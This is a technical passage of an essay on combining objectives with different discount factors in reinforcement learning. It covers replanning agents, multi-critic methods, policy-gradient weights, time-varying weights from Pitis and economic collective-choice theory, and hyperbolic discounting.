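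Another way to combine a short-term and a long-term goal is to discount the first and take the long-run average of the second. Feinberg and Shwartz argue that two discount factors are easier to work with, because a mixture of discounted and average reward may have no optimal policy. If the robot's hardware counted only through its long-run average, postponing the switch by one more step would always gain a little speed without lowering that average. But a robot that postponed the switch forever would have an average hardware reward of zero. With a discount factor of 0.999 for hardware, every postponed step reduces the hardware return, so there is a best time to switch. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that, when constraints are added, an optimal policy may need some randomisation, but only before it becomes stationary.

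### The replanning agent

All this assumes that the agent carries out the plan it chose at the first step, which is known as precommitment. A replanning agent instead restarts its discounting at every step and takes the action that looks best from that point.

At the first step, the robot's best plan is to drive fast for 77 steps and gently after that, so it drives fast. At the second step, discounting restarts from zero. A fast step is again worth 1 and a gentle one 0.5, so the best plan is still 77 fast steps followed by gentle driving. The same thing happens at every later step, so the robot never starts driving gently.

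Judged from the first step, this behavior is worth 100, compared with 517 for the original plan and 500 for never driving fast. The robot behaves exactly as it would without the hardware objective. Each discount function is time-consistent on its own, but their sum is not, because the weight of speed relative to hardware depends on how far away the rewards are. Whether the agent should be bound by its first plan is a separate dispute.

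The service from the previous section shows both the benefit and the danger of separate factors. It reduces speed by five units and prevents 0.01 units of wear at every later step. With a hardware discount factor of 0.999, the prevented wear is worth about ten units, so the agent accepts the service if this is its only chance, which is what the owner wants.

If the workshop is always open, waiting one step reduces the discounted loss of speed by 0.05 units and gives up only 0.01 units of savings. The best plan from any moment is to have the service 178 steps later, so an agent that replans never has it. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.999 would have the service at once.

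### Training separate critics

A learning system usually trains critics to predict future reward and chooses actions based on their predictions, rather than computing a plan in advance. The obvious design for the summed criterion has one critic per objective, each with its own discount factor. Each critic estimates the *Q-value* of every available action, which is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now. The agent adds up the critics' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

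A Q-value depends on the agent's later actions, so the designer has to decide which policy each critic should evaluate. Each critic can evaluate the policy that would be best for its own objective, which *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls egocentric planning. Alternatively, every critic can evaluate the policy that the agent actually follows. The table gives the resulting Q-values for the robot.

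| Later behaviour that the critics predict | Speed: fast / gentle | Hardware: fast / gentle | Total: fast / gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objective's own best policy | 100 / 99 | 499.5 / 500 | 599.5 / 599 |
| Shared policy, always gentle | 1 / 0 | 499.5 / 500 | 500.5 / 500 |
| Shared policy, always fast | 100 / 99 | 0 / 0.5 | 100 / 99.5 |

Fast driving scores half a unit higher in every row. The robot's choice does not change what happens later, so the two actions differ only in their immediate rewards of 1 and 0.5. Under both designs, the robot therefore drives fast forever, as the replanning agent does.

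Egocentric critics can also overestimate value, even with a single discount factor. In the first row, the speed critic's estimate is based on the robot driving fast from now on, and the hardware critic's on it driving gently. The robot cannot do both, and the total of 599.5 is more than any plan can achieve. Laroche and colleagues show that such overestimates can leave an agent stuck. In their example, the agent can wait or pursue one of two goals, either of which ends the task. If each goal gives a reward of 1, pursuing one is worth 1, but the critics' values for waiting add up to 2γ, because each estimate is based on the agent pursuing that critic's goal next. With any discount factor above 0.5, the agent waits forever.

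The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game in which the player collects fruit and avoids ghosts. With a factor of 0.9, an agent with egocentric critics went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but a factor that low is no use for an objective whose rewards are far away. An agent whose critics evaluated the shared policy played nearly as well with a factor of 0.9, and it did much better when rewards were noisy.

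Russell and Zimdars had already recommended such critics in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They trained each one with Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. They showed that the combined agent then reaches the best overall policy, which it doesn't do if each critic uses Q-learning instead.

The optimality proof that Laroche and colleagues give for shared-policy critics shows why separate discount factors spoil this result. If all critics have the same factor, their equations add up to

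Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

where Q is the total, r is the combined reward and a′ is the action with the highest total in the next state. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy. With separate factors, the last term becomes Σₖ γₖ · Qₖ(s′, a′). The agent will still choose a′ to maximise the plain sum of the Qₖ, but from one step earlier the best choice would maximise the sum weighted by the γₖ. The two sums can favour different actions, so the critics correctly predict the behaviour of an agent that is not following the best plan.

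Sometimes the policy does not even converge with these critics. Suppose they evaluate a policy of never having the service. Having it now is then worth about 5 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent goes to the workshop. But once the policy is to go immediately, going now is worth 4.99 and waiting one step is worth 5.03, so the agent waits. Neither fixed rule, going or waiting, chooses the action with the higher estimated value under that rule.

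Separate discount factors cause less trouble when they are used only to help an agent learn. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained ten critics to evaluate one shared policy on the same reward, each with a different factor. A small network learned how much weight to give each critic in each state. Its training target was the undiscounted return, so the goal stayed the same whichever critics got the most weight.

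### The weights that policy gradients leave out

Developers often train robots with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. These methods use the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), on legged robots that move objects without gripping them, uses three critics and combines their advantages in a weighted sum:

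A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃

*APEX* (2025) likewise trains one critic for a robot's style of movement and one for its task. Both systems use the same discount factor for all their critics, because the separate critics are meant to make the rewards easier to balance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) tested separate factors for a game's own reward and for a curiosity bonus that encouraged exploration. A higher factor improved results when applied to the game reward but worsened them when applied to the bonus.

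In the fast-or-gentle example, summing the advantages gives the same result as summing the Q-values. Compared with a gentle step, a fast one gains 1 unit of speed and loses 0.5 units of hardware reward. The discount factors cancel out, leaving the sum 0.5 higher for the fast step, so training makes fast driving more and more likely.

Normalising the advantages doesn't help. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) rescales each critic's advantages to a common size before adding them. With exact critics, the robot's gain in speed and loss in hardware would then cancel, so training would not change the policy. Any weights the designer added would decide the outcome, regardless of the discount factors.

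The correct gradient of the summed criterion for a stationary policy includes an extra weight for each objective:

∇V = E[ Σₜ Σₖ γₖᵗ · Aₖ(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The weights γₖᵗ reduce the influence of later steps. Over an endless run they add up to 100 for speed and 1,000 for hardware. Fast driving therefore gains 100 × 1 = 100 and loses 1,000 × 0.5 = 500, so training moves towards always driving gently, which is worth 500, the most a stationary policy can achieve. Each objective needs its own weight because multiplying the summed advantage by one common γᵗ would still favour fast driving.

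In practice, developers usually leave these weights out. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that none included the weights explicitly. Only one of the eight accompanying papers noted the omission.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, shows the effect of omitting the discount weights in a simple case. An agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 and loses reward according to how far its action is from its position, but its policy can use only one number for all positions. The best number is 0.5 without discounting and lower with discounting, because early positions then count for more. Training with the weights found the lower number, while training without them stayed at about 0.5 even with a discount factor of 0.5.

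Thomas also proved that, under certain conditions, a family of algorithms without the weights follows the gradient of average reward. One sufficient condition is that the policy does not affect which states the agent visits. The fast-or-gentle example meets this condition, and fast driving does have the higher average reward, 1 unit per step against 0.5 for gentle driving. This result may satisfy a designer who agrees with Naik and colleagues that average reward is the real aim. But a designer who chose 0.99 and 0.999 to express different degrees of patience would get the same robot with any other pair of factors.

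When actions do affect later states, the result is less clear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual unweighted update as an approximation to the gradient of undiscounted reward, with an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. Nota and Thomas proved that this update need not be the gradient of any objective, and constructed a task in which it leads to the worst possible policy. In that task, the policy has a single parameter that applies in every state, and the discount factor is 0. Repeating one action earns 1, then −2, then 100, while repeating the other earns −1, then 2, then −100. The first action is better with or without discounting, but the unweighted update favours the second because it counts the −2 as fully as the initial 1 and ignores the 100.

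Such failures are evidently not typical, since algorithms without the weights work well on many tasks. Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question and caution that their proof covers the basic update but not every refinement in a complete algorithm. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) offer a partial explanation in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. If the designer wants undiscounted reward, the correct weights all equal 1, and the critic's discount factor only makes its predictions easier to learn. This does not justify omitting the weights when the discount factors are meant to express the designer's preferences.

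Thomas notes that restoring the weights makes the algorithm ignore most of its data when the discount factor is low. At 0.99, the speed objective's weight falls below 1% after 459 steps, so the robot learns almost nothing about speed from later experience. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) adds that the weights lack theoretical support when an algorithm learns from batches of data, and that they can make performance worse. It proposes instead to correct for how often the agent visits each state.

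The designer can also use the augmented state, which lets the policy observe the time, and reduce the speed reward by 0.9% per step. This allows an ordinary algorithm with a single discount factor of 0.999. Fast driving then loses its advantage after 77 steps, so the robot can learn the plan worth 517 without the extra weights. The designer still has to decide when the clock starts, because a robot whose clock restarted every morning would drive fast for the first 77 steps of each day.

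## Changing the weights of objectives as the agent acts

The replanning robot never drives gently because it resets speed to its full weight at every step. It would follow its original plan if it remembered how far that weight had already fallen. In 2023, Pitis derived this kind of memory from rules for consistent choice. When objectives have different discount factors, no fixed set of weights satisfies these rules, but weights that change as the agent acts can.

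### An agent that keeps putting off work

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses at every step between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Under the summed criterion, four of its plans have these values:

- always play: 1.00
- always work: 3.00
- play once, then always work: 3.20
- play twice, then always work: 3.18

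The agent therefore plays once and intends to work from then on. But like the replanning robot, it faces the same choice at every step, so it never starts working and ends up following the worst plan on the list.

### Why fixed weights fail

Perhaps adding up the returns is the mistake, and some other way of combining the objectives would avoid the problem. Pitis rules this out for any method that meets four conditions:

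- *Expected utility.* This condition from Pitis's 2019 axioms applies to each objective's ranking of plans and to the overall ranking.
- *Dynamic consistency.* This form of time consistency, also from the 2019 axioms, applies to the same rankings.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the overall ranking is indifferent too.
- *Technical conditions.* The method must work for any set of objectives, whatever their discount factors, and every objective must be able to affect the result.

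Pareto indifference is weaker than the usual Pareto principle, which also requires the overall ranking to follow every unanimous preference. Pitis chose the weaker version so that a designer could give a sociopath's preferences negative weight.

Two known results turn these conditions into equations. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that expected utility and Pareto indifference together force the overall value to be a weighted sum:

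V_Σ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

Here c is a constant, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the same in every state and for every plan. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, but an agent may have uncountably many possible futures. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version that covers this case. The other result is the Bellman equation that Pitis had already derived from expected utility and dynamic consistency. It gives the overall ranking a single discount factor, γ_Σ, for each state and action.

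The two results contradict each other when the objectives have different factors. Suppose the robot is about to act and compares two plans for what comes afterwards. The hardware objective is indifferent between them, and the speed objective puts one of them 10 units ahead, measured after the action. Before the action, the speed objective counts this lead as 9.9 units, because its factor is 0.99. By Harsanyi's formula, the overall lead before the action is therefore w₁ × 9.9. By the overall Bellman equation, it is γ_Σ × w₁ × 10. Both can be true only if

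w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ

A pair of plans that differ only in their value for the hardware gives, in the same way,

w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ

Neither weight is zero, because each objective must be able to affect the result. The overall discount factor would therefore have to equal both 0.99 and 0.999. The conditions can all hold only if the objectives have the same discount factor, in which case an ordinary weighted sum works.

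The proof needs pairs of plans whose values differ under only one objective. Pitis constructs them by mixing two plans at random, with the odds set so that the mixture and a third plan have equal value under one objective. The theorem therefore assumes at least three plans, none of which is a mixture of the other two. It also concerns methods that must work for any objectives. A factor of 0.99 would rank all the robot's plans correctly if nothing the robot did affected its hardware.

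### Weights that depend on history

The contradiction arises because the same weights apply before and after the action. Harsanyi's theorem requires this only if the overall ranking compares plans that start in different states, as if the agent could choose where to begin. A real agent never makes that choice, since it can only decide how to continue from where it is. Pitis therefore gives up these comparisons and lets the weights depend on the history. The two equations become a rule for updating each objective's weight:

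wₖ(after the action) · γ_Σ = wₖ(before the action) · γₖ

Each step scales an objective's weight in proportion to its discount factor. In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1. If γ_Σ is 1, after one step they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again would then earn 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while working would earn 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore switches to work, and it keeps working because the weight of play continues to fall faster.

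The agent can add one number per objective, yₖ, to the state instead of storing its whole history. Each yₖ starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by γₖ/γ_Σ at every step. The agent's reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its starting weight and its current yₖ. With these numbers in the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again.

If the discount factors are constant, yₖ equals (γₖ/γ_Σ)ᵗ after t steps. If γ_Σ is also set to the highest factor, the rewards fade exactly as they do in Feinberg and Shwartz's theory, which adds the time to the state. The robot's speed number drops below one half after 77 steps, so the robot switches to gentle driving at the same point as before. A step counter holds the same information as the yₖ, so with constant factors the method gives a new justification for their older construction.

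When the discount factors depend on states or actions, the running weights depend on what the agent has done as well as on how much time has passed. Suppose the customer who pays for speed has a 1% chance of leaving at each gentle step but only a 0.1% chance at each fast one, and the robot cannot tell whether the customer is still there. The discount factor for speed is then 0.99 for gentle steps and 0.999 for fast ones, while the discount factor for hardware is always 0.999.

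A robot that has driven fast for 100 steps still gives speed its full weight, so it should drive fast forever. A robot that has driven gently for 100 steps gives speed a weight of only 0.40. A fast step is worth less to it than the 0.5 units from a gentle one, so it should drive gently forever. The two robots can be in the same place, with the same wear and charge, and still have different best actions because their speed numbers differ, even though the time and step count are the same for both.

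### The overall discount factor

The update rule determines how the weights change relative to one another, but it doesn't determine γ_Σ. The equation still holds if a designer doubles γ_Σ and halves all the updated weights. Pitis mentions several ways to choose γ_Σ, such as setting it to the highest individual discount factor or making the weights add up to 1 at every step. With equal starting weights, the second method would start the robot's γ_Σ at 0.9945, and it would rise towards 0.999 as the weight on speed fell.

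The choice of γ_Σ doesn't change the behavior of an agent that calculates exactly, because with constant factors, a reward t steps from the start is always multiplied by its own γₖᵗ. Some choices may still make learning easier. No weight grows if γ_Σ is 0.999, but if it is 0.99, the hardware weight grows by 0.9% per step and is about 8,500 times its starting value after 1,000 steps, so the critics have to predict ever larger rewards.

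The deeper difficulty is that γ_Σ compares value across histories, setting how much one unit of overall value after the action counts relative to one unit before it. Researchers cannot infer the right setting from the agent's choices, because the agent never chooses between histories. Pitis calls this a normative question and leaves it open, warning researchers not to accept an answer merely because it seems to work. The setting starts to affect behaviour once an agent blends its old weights with new ones, as in Pitis's proposal of historical discounting, because the scale of the old weights then determines how much they count.

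### Groups whose members differ in patience

Economists have studied the same problem in groups such as households, company boards and parliaments. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple who are time-inconsistent together even though each partner is time-consistent. The partners, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and add up their utilities. They can each get 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. The first option is worth 20 in total and the second 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move one day into the future, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the couple prefers to wait for the 15.

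Jackson and Yariv assume that all members of a group receive the same stream of consumption and discount it exponentially, each with their own factor. The group ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function that follows every unanimous preference. Jackson and Yariv prove that such a function can be time-consistent only if it uses some member's discount factor. If all members have different factors, a time-consistent function must rank streams exactly as that member does. They call this member a dictator.

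The word "dictatorial" overstates the result. Pakhnin (2021) points out in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a group that always adopted its median member's preferences would count as dictatorial in this sense, even though it could follow a different person's preferences if its membership changed.

The theorem rules out the obvious compromise of picking a discount factor between those of the members. Jackson and Yariv show why with two members whose factors are 0 and 1 and a group factor of 1/2. Suppose a change adds 1 unit today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. The member with factor 0 counts only today and gains 1. The member with factor 1 counts all days equally and also gains 1. With a factor of 1/2, the group's total is 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it rejects a change that both members want.

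Stéphane Zuber had published a closely related theorem in 2011. It concerns a planner who adds up individual utilities with the same weights at every date, when each person has a separate stream of consumption. According to Pakhnin, the theorem shows that such a planner can be both time-consistent and stationary only if everyone discounts exponentially with the same factor. The robot's two objectives resemble Zuber's individuals, since speed and hardware have separate rewards. Two co-owners who share the robot's profits but differ in patience would instead fit Jackson and Yariv's assumptions. A conflict is harder to prove when everyone shares one stream, because the group then has fewer options to disagree about.

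### What the economic theorems assume about time

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties:

- *Time invariance:* the group judges the future by the same rule at every date.
- *Stationarity:* seen from one fixed date, delaying two options equally never changes which is better.

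Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors, as Constantine and Patience do, must violate stationarity, so it can keep either time consistency or time invariance but not both. The replanning robot keeps time invariance, while a robot that changes the weights of its objectives as it acts keeps time consistency.

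Millner and Heal proved that a group that sums its members' utilities is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor. Their rule, published five years before Pitis's, is the same update with the weights scaled to add up to 1. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also uses time-varying weights to make consistent group choices possible.

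The weights can change even when the agent's underlying preferences stay fixed. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, measured from the starting date. Past utility is fixed, so only future utility affects decisions, and it is still discounted from the starting date.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a hotel owned by Alice and Bob, which earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million and bring in nothing for a year, but each would earn $6 million a year after that. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, would expand immediately, while Bob, whose factor is 1/3, would never expand. Their combined value is $13 million if they expand immediately, $13.5 million if they never do, and $14.1 million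 if they wait two years.

Using the running weights to decide one year at a time leads to the same decision. Waiting one more year always costs Alice $0.67 million and gains Bob $1.67 million, as valued in the year of the decision. The table shows these amounts multiplied by the owners' current weights, with γ_Σ set to 1.

| Year | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's weighted loss from waiting | Bob's weighted gain from waiting | Decision |
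|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | wait |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | wait |
| 2 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.30 | 0.19 | expand |

An agent that reset both weights to 1 every year would always plan to expand two years later and would never do it.

The best strategy for such problems needs to remember only how many steps have passed. Bahmani and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. Restricting the agent to stationary policies does not make the search easier. Deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected.

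Running weights also let the most patient party take over eventually, as in Feinberg and Shwartz's theory. Pakhnin explains that when people consume separately, any efficient allocation eventually leaves everyone except the most patient person with next to nothing, even if the difference in patience is tiny. When people share one stream, the group becomes as patient as its most patient member, and nobody loses their share. The robot's speed objective is like a less patient person who consumes separately, because it has its own reward and earns none of it after the first 77 steps.

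Evidence about how people decide for groups is hard to interpret. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, subjects chose payment streams for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present, and fewer than 2% met the researchers' definition of time consistency. Millner and Heal object that subjects made each choice only once. The experiment therefore tested stationarity, which any planner who cares about all the members should violate. To test time consistency, the researchers would have to ask the same subjects to choose again after the first payment arrived. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, which found considerable support for a model in which the weights of household members change in the time-consistent way.

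### Which assumption to give up

For a defender of a single discount factor, the easiest requirement to reject is that the method work for objectives with different factors. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that every objective should share. If one exists, the impossibility result no longer applies. This reply is convincing for parcels and repairs if one operator pays for both. It is weaker for injuries, because the defender would have to show that the people at risk are wrong to be more patient than the delivery company.

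Another option is to weaken the Pareto principle. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only when each option is a single reward on a single date. If the group must also be time consistent, and its comparison of two dates must depend only on how members discount those dates, then its discount factor must be a geometric mean of the members' factors. Two co-owners with factors of 0.99 and 0.999 and equal influence would have a group factor of about 0.9945. The group's factor would be constant, but the group could still reject a change that every member wants if the change affected three dates, as in Jackson and Yariv's example.

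The economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke weaken the principle differently. As Pakhnin explains, their planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if all later generations share it too. The planner can then use a single discount factor, and if members value outcomes differently, it can be any factor above the most patient member's. Treating the robot's objectives at each later step as a new generation would mean using a factor above 0.999 for all of them. This gives a principled reason to raise the common factor, but the robot would still learn more slowly and have less incentive to finish quickly.

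A group can also reconcile its members' different discount rates by giving up expected utility. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers gambles on when a reward will arrive. A group that respects unanimity and maximises expected discounted utility must share the preferences of one member. If the group instead takes the certain delay that each member finds as good as the gamble, and averages these delays, it can reflect several discount rates and remain stationary. Pakhnin reports another such rule, from Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, in which the value of a stream is the lowest value any member gives it. These rules are hard to use in reinforcement learning, because the standard Bellman equation relies on averaging and adding values.

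Someone who thinks preferences may legitimately change would give up dynamic consistency. Pitis also makes this case, arguing that a fully consistent agent keeps acting on the preferences it had at the first step, however much its owners' wishes change. But an agent without dynamic consistency can do worse even when nobody's preferences have changed. In the work-and-play example, an agent that starts afresh at each step gets 1.00 instead of 3.20.

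Millner and Heal suggest that the choice should depend on whether the same people are present throughout. In their first example, a planner divides an inheritance equally between twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, so it gives Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would leave the savings alone. Miyagishima reaches a similar view in *Time-consistent fair social choice*. Even among people with identical preferences, efficiency and time consistency conflict with a duty to reduce inequality regardless of how it arose, so Miyagishima argues that fairness should take past choices into account.

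Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers oil. Each generation decides how much to extract, and earlier generations have no vote. Millner and Heal predict that such groups will make time-invariant decisions, but they don't claim that the groups are right to do so. A delivery robot with one long-term owner is closer to the twins, because the owner who enjoyed the fast deliveries also pays for the repairs. A robot that a city operates for decades under successive elected councils is closer to the oil example.

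## Hyperbolic discounting and mixtures of horizons

Constantine and Patience each discount exponentially, but as a couple they become more patient the further ahead they look. Many people seem to do the same on their own. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern with a single curve,

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the weights fall at first. An agent can approximate the curve by training critics with many different discount factors, so it looks like a close relative of separate factors for separate objectives. But the curve depends only on how far away a reward is, not on which objective the reward belongs to.

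### Preference reversal

The *one-step factor*, d(t + 1)/d(t), is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps when its delay grows from t to t + 1 steps. Under hyperbolic discounting, this factor rises with t. The table shows the factor for k = 1, along with the present values of two options: 1 unit after t steps, or 1.1 units after t + 1 steps.

| Delay t | One-step factor | Value of 1 at t | Value of 1.1 at t + 1 | Choice |
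|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | take the 1 |
| 9 | 10/11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | indifferent |
| 365 | 366/367 | 0.00273 | 0.00300 | wait for the 1.1 |

This switch is a *preference reversal*, which no single exponential factor can produce. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) describes the same choice with offers of $1 million and $1.1 million. It notes that people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward, so the reversal might not appear with $1 and $1.10.

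Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how a reversal can leave an agent worse off. The agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise a step later for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 a step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. If it restarts its discounting at the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, having paid for a membership it doesn't use. An agent that foresaw this change of mind would not have bought the membership.

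### Reasons to discount hyperbolically

One reason to use a hyperbolic curve is that it fits human and animal behaviour. Fedus and colleagues cite experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted hyperbolically, though they note that researchers have debated how accurate the model is. A good fit is a reason to use the curve in a model of people, but it gives a delivery company little reason to make its robots discount the same way.

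Uncertainty about risk is a better reason for a designer. A process that stops at a known constant rate λ survives to step t with probability e^(−λt), which is the exponential case. In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens if the rate is constant but unknown. The agent then has to average the survival curves over the rates it considers possible. If its belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly hyperbolic:

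∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The average falls more slowly at long delays because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose the robot's chance of a permanent shutdown is either 10% or 0.1% per step, and both are equally likely at first. The robot's chance of surviving the first step is about 95%. If it is still running after 50 steps, the probability that it faces the 10% risk has fallen to 0.5%, and its chance of surviving the next step is 99.8%. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the corresponding rule for a more general family of beliefs. For the hyperbola, the expected hazard rate after surviving t steps is k/(1 + kt).

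However, this argument does not justify changing one's mind. An agent that plans to wait 366 steps for the reward of 1.1 and survives for 365 has learned that the hazard is low, so it still applies a one-step factor of 366/367 and still waits. If it restarted its discounting and applied 1/2, it would ignore that evidence. Uncertain hazard therefore supports hyperbolic discounting measured from a fixed start. Planning to wait and then taking the smaller reward needs another justification, such as a new and unknown risk attached to each offer.

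*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the case where two properties hold together. The discount depends only on the delay, and discounts multiply, so the discount over two steps is the product of the discounts over each step. A hyperbola with a fixed start keeps only the second property. Its first two one-step factors are 1/2 and 2/3, which multiply to the correct weight of 1/3. If the hyperbola restarts at every step, the discount depends only on the delay, but the one-step factors no longer give the correct two-step weight, because 1/2 times 1/2 is 1/4 rather than 1/3.

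The hyperbola also depends on a particular belief about the hazard. If the agent considers all rates from 0 to k equally likely, the curve is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) instead. Fedus and colleagues tested how much this matters in Pathworld, an environment where the agent chooses once between paths, and longer paths lead to larger rewards but carry more risk. When the hyperbolic agent's belief about the hazard was right, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single exponential factor. When the true hazard followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266, so most of the advantage was gone. Fedus and colleagues give the same caution as Dewanto and Gallagher about risks that depend on the agent's behaviour.

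Animals might produce such a curve by combining signals from many dopamine neurons that discount exponentially at different rates. These neurons respond to the difference between expected and received reward, much like the errors that train a critic. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, analysed 50 of them in mice that had learned to associate four odours with water after delays of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Exponential curves fitted the neurons' responses better than hyperbolic ones, but the discount factors varied widely, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. Neurons with high factors in this task also tended to have high factors in a second one. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also argue that these neurons carry more information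 than a single average of discounted reward. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that different parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals, use different horizons. It is less clear that mice combine these signals to discount hyperbolically, because the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with discounting in the animals' licking. The mice were also predicting only one reward, water, so the variation in factors is not evidence that brains use a separate discount factor for each objective.

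### Building the curve from exponential critics

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward for reinforcement learning because the standard Bellman equation needs a constant factor. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, got around this with a model made of many small agents, each with its own exponential factor, whose combined behaviour was hyperbolic. Fedus and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Their starting point is Sozou's average, rewritten in terms of discount factors instead of hazard rates:

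1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

For k = 1, the weight w(γ) is 1 for every discount factor γ, so the hyperbola is the average of all exponential curves with factors between 0 and 1. At a delay of one step, this average is 1/2. At longer delays, the curves with low factors are close to zero, and the remaining curves fall slowly.

Values follow the same pattern. For a given policy, a Q-value is an expected sum of rewards multiplied by their discount weights. Replacing each hyperbolic weight with the integral, and then changing the order of the sum and the integral, gives

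Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) · Q_γ(s, a) dγ

Each Q_γ obeys an ordinary Bellman equation, so standard methods can learn it. The agent can train a limited number of critics with factors γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and approximate the integral with a sum:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) · w(γᵢ) · Q_γᵢ(s, a)

The critics can be small heads on one shared network, so adding more takes little extra computation. The choice of k and the discount factors fixes the weights in the sum in advance.

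The approximation is good at short delays but poor at long ones. Suppose an agent with k = 1 uses ten equally weighted critics with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15, up to 0.95. At a delay of nine steps, the combined weight is 0.096, close to the correct 0.1. At 100 steps, it is 0.0006 instead of 0.0099, because only the critic with the highest factor still contributes noticeably, and its weight decays exponentially. Fedus and colleagues place more of their factors near 1, but they cap the highest one because learning can become unstable close to 1.

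With the exact hyperbola, returns can be infinite in tasks that never end. An agent with k = 1 that earned one unit of reward at every step forever would have a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Schultheis and colleagues proved that raising 1/(1 + kt) to a power greater than 1 keeps values finite when rewards are bounded. Because the plain hyperbola does not guarantee finite values, Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end.

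### Why fixed weights restart the clock

The equation for Q_hyp holds for one given policy, but the agent still has to choose that policy. In each state, Fedus and colleagues' agent sums its critics' values with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total. Moghimi and colleagues object that this pursues an objective that resets at every step. The resulting stationary policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective. The replanning robot has the same weakness, though its critics cover speed and hardware rather than different horizons. If the critics learn by ordinary Q-learning, they are also egocentric, so their sum can overestimate what the agent can achieve.

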